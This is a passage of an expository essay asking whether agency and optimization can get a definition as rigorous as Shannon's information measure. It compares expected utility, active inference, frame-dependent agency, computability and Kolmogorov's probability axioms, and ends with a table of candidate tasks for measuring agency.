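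Wentworth wants equally robust definitions of goals, optimization and world models because an AI system trained on human judgments may learn to produce results that only look good. He accepts that people sometimes succeed without a definition. For example, encryption with a random key as long as the message and used only once was obviously secure long before anyone proved it. But people made disastrous mistakes with encryption, and without a proof they could not easily tell which parts of a method mattered.

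### Is there one concept to define?

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel acknowledge that utility functions may already be the right definition, or "True Name", they were looking for. Probability does not measure information directly, so Shannon had to derive a new quantity from it, but utility may already measure optimization directly. Their theorem gives some support to this view, since only a rescaled expected utility met their first six requirements.

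Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives a reason to expect agents to maximize expected utility. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for a series of swaps that leaves it with what it had at the start, so competition may remove such agents. But real agents cannot do the calculations that exact maximization requires. Levine therefore also describes active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent's goal is a probability distribution g over the observations it would like to make. A creature that expects a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. For a single step, the agent chooses the plan with the lowest value of

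average of log₂(1/g(x)) − I(z;x),

where x is the observation and z is the hidden state of the world. As in Wentworth's measure of optimization, minimizing the average surprise alone is the same as maximizing expected utility, here with log₂ g(x) as the utility. The mutual information adds a reward for learning.

This reward can change what the agent does. Suppose an agent can look at a coin under a cup or leave the cup alone. Its goal distribution assigns probability 0.4 to seeing no coin and 0.3 each to seeing heads and tails. Leaving the cup alone scores 1.32 bits. Looking has an average surprise of 1.74 bits but reveals 1 bit about the coin, so it scores 0.74. The agent prefers the lower score and looks, whereas an expected-utility maximizer with no use for the information would leave the cup alone.

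Other accounts differ more. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) defends a definition based on utility but notes that some definitions treat agency as self-maintenance. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) claims broad agreement that agency involves more than maximizing expected utility. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) gives a working definition whose first component is a goal, but does not specify when an agent has satisfied a goal or who may change it.

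*We are confused about agency*, a post that LessWrong readers discussed in 2026, suggests that agency may resemble life. Living things share principles such as evolution, and thermodynamics limits what they can do, but they work by many different mechanisms. The post's author expects the same of agency and sees no reason why agents with limited computing power should have an elegant, complete theory. One reader answered that any theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of unlimited ones as the limits are relaxed. The author replied that this is a condition such a theory would have to meet, not evidence that there is one. (Channel coding does have a theory of this kind, since the formula for short blocks approaches capacity as the blocks grow.)

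Another reader used the comparison with life to argue the opposite. After Linnaeus, biologists had a category for every species and might have thought their concepts were in good order, but they lacked the theory of natural selection. The useful ideas we already have about agency are therefore weak evidence that nothing deeper remains to be found.

But biology made progress without a unit of life, even after Darwin. If agency is similar, the limits on gamblers and controllers are like the thermodynamic limits on organisms, which are important but do not define life. The comparison is a good reason not to insist on a single score for agency, but it is not a reason to stop looking for more theorems.

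### Measuring agency within a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we must make several choices before we can say whether a system is an agent. They call these choices a reference frame. We must choose where the system ends. A stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. We must also choose the variables in our causal model, which can determine whether the system appears to cause its own actions.

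We must also choose which goals count, since any behavior fits some goal. We could describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C as having that goal, and a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with anything a system does. Finally, we must decide what counts as adapting. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work.

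Levine describes the related difficulty that we cannot infer both an agent's goal and its beliefs from its behavior alone. A doctor who prescribes a drug may want to cure the patient and believe that the drug works, or may want to kill the patient and believe that it is poison.

Agency could have a coding theorem even if it is frame-dependent. Entropy similarly depends on the choice of probabilities, as Shannon's example of the digits of π showed. The compression theorem still holds once those probabilities are fixed, and a theorem about agency could likewise hold within any given frame.

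The difficulty is that the choice of frame is arbitrary, according to Abel and colleagues. An engineer, by contrast, has a practical reason to choose one set of probabilities, because a bad choice makes messages longer. Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers might choose frames by how well the frames predict or explain a system. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we should treat something as an agent when doing so is useful. MacDermott and colleagues based their measure of goal-directedness on the same idea. Prediction would then be the task that gives people a reason to prefer one frame to another.

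### Does the theory need experiments?

In *Agent foundations* (2025), Altair compares the search for a theory of agency, often called agent foundations, with computer science. He argues that once people had a useful definition of computation, they could answer important questions without checking against reality. But he doubts that Archimedes could have discovered the theory of computation, even though discovering it in principle takes only thought.

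*Bunk in AF* (2026), a short post on the same research, rejects the compromise that agent foundations needs more empirical grounding. According to the post, either a theory of agency is possible without experiments or agent foundations is not really a field. A contributor to *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* adds that nobody can experiment on superintelligence before it exists. Critics reply that researchers who cannot think of a relevant experiment have no way to discover that their theory is about the wrong thing.

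*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026) is about how much a theory of agency must assume about our universe. We can work out what a Turing machine can compute using pure mathematics, but we need physics to work out what a real chip can compute. The post doesn't establish which kind of question agency is, and its author calls the text incoherent and is revising it.

Information theory suggests that the choice in *Bunk in AF* is too narrow. Shannon's proofs needed no experiments, but he had to test readers to estimate the entropy of English. Measurements cannot refute the compression theorem, but they can show that a particular source does not meet its conditions. Similarly, in research on agents, the method of Richens and colleagues also worked on test agents too unreliable for their theorem to cover. The experiment did not affect the proof, but it suggested that useful models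 can exist under weaker conditions.

### Computability and probability

Two of the most successful definitions of the 1930s had no coding theorem. Alan Turing defined computability in 1936, when a "computer" usually meant a person who calculated. He reasoned that such a person, following rules with pencil and paper, uses a finite list of symbols, looks at only a few at a time and has a finite number of states of mind. Turing then described a machine that works the same way on a paper tape. As *Hypercomputation* (2012) notes, he analyzed only the mechanical steps of a calculation, not the thoughts that accompany them.

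The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a machine of this kind can calculate everything a person can calculate by following rules. It equates an informal idea with a formal one, so it is not a theorem in the ordinary sense. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) attributes the status of Turing's definition to its agreement with later ones. In 1937 Turing proved that his machines and Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, which defines functions by rules of substitution, can compute the same functions on whole numbers. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) calls this a forceful argument for the thesis.

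Agreement between definitions was probably not enough by itself. Church and Stephen Kleene had already proved two earlier definitions equivalent, but the logician Kurt Gödel seems to have accepted the thesis only after Turing's analysis. People still dispute what the thesis covers. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) argues that Turing meant it to apply to machines as well as people, and cites a 1947 lecture in which he equated rule-of-thumb processes with machine processes.

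Turing's definition had an independent task, since people could understand following rules without knowing about his machines. It also supported a kind of converse, because a problem that no Turing machine can solve is beyond anyone who works by rules alone. Turing used this to settle David Hilbert's earlier question of whether a mechanical method can decide which logical formulas are provable. The case is therefore evidence against requiring a formula for a limit, but not against requiring an independent task.

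Andrei Kolmogorov's definition of probability is a better argument that a definition doesn't need a task. His 1933 axioms require that probabilities are never negative, that all outcomes together have probability 1, and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up, even for an infinite sequence of events. Richard von Mises had proposed a more operational definition, in which probability is the long-run frequency of a result in a suitably irregular sequence. Most mathematicians preferred Kolmogorov's axioms, largely because so much followed from them, including the law of large numbers.

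A coin with any bias satisfies Kolmogorov's axioms, so the axioms do not determine the probability of heads. People can estimate that probability from frequencies. The axioms for expected utility likewise describe how a utility function must behave without fixing anyone's utilities. The success of probability theory is therefore a good reason to accept utility as a basic concept without a coding theorem. It is a weaker reason to accept a score for agency, because rival scores give different numbers even when everyone agrees on the probabilities and utilities.

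Definitions of agency have not yet passed either test. The agent that looks under the cup and the agent that leaves it alone fit two different definitions, so these definitions do not agree the way definitions of computability did. None of them has become the basis of most later work, as Kolmogorov's axioms did.

### What an agreed task would require

Long before 1948, anyone who sent a telegram knew what it was supposed to do and could recognize a failure by comparing the words received with the words sent. Speed mattered too, and Morse code already gave its shortest signal to E, the most common letter in English. Shannon still had to make the task precise, but engineers could recognize the result as an idealized version of the task they already had.

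For agency, people have proposed several tasks that would lead to different measures:

| Task | What counts as failure | What people would have to agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Make a reinvested resource grow | Growing more slowly than possible | Whether growth can represent other goals |
| Bring a system into a predictable state | Remaining entropy | Which states are desirable |
| Keep itself intact | Breaking down | Whether risking damage for another goal counts against it |
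| Achieve many goals on request | Succeeding less often than possible | Which goals to include and how to weight them |
| Complete work that takes people a long time | Leaving the work unfinished or wrong | Which work and which people to compare with |
| Behave predictably, given a goal | An observer's wrong predictions | Which goals the observer may assume |

AI systems are already measured by their ability to complete long tasks. Levine describes a system's time horizon as the length of task it completes about half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would take. On a set of software tasks, the horizon rose from seconds in 2019 to about 16 hours in May 2026. Measuring it requires no definition of a goal or a belief. However, METR, which measures the horizon, considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and no theorem relates the horizon to a limit.

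Achieving many goals on request is probably the best candidate for a theorem, because Richens and colleagues already compare an agent's success with the best possible. Researchers would have to agree on the environments and on how to weigh success at an easy goal against failure at a hard one. They would also have to limit the agent's information, time and computing power, since otherwise the best possible agent is one that makes no mistakes. In communication, noise sets such a limit, and an engineer can measure it before choosing a code. An equivalent theorem for agents would have to predict the best possible success from a few such measurable limits.

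Agreement may also be difficult because people are interested in agency for different reasons. A safety inspector may want to know which goals an AI system could achieve if someone misused it, while a biologist may want to know how a cell keeps itself alive. A single measure might not serve both, just as no single entropy measures both how much space a secret takes to store and how hard it is to guess.
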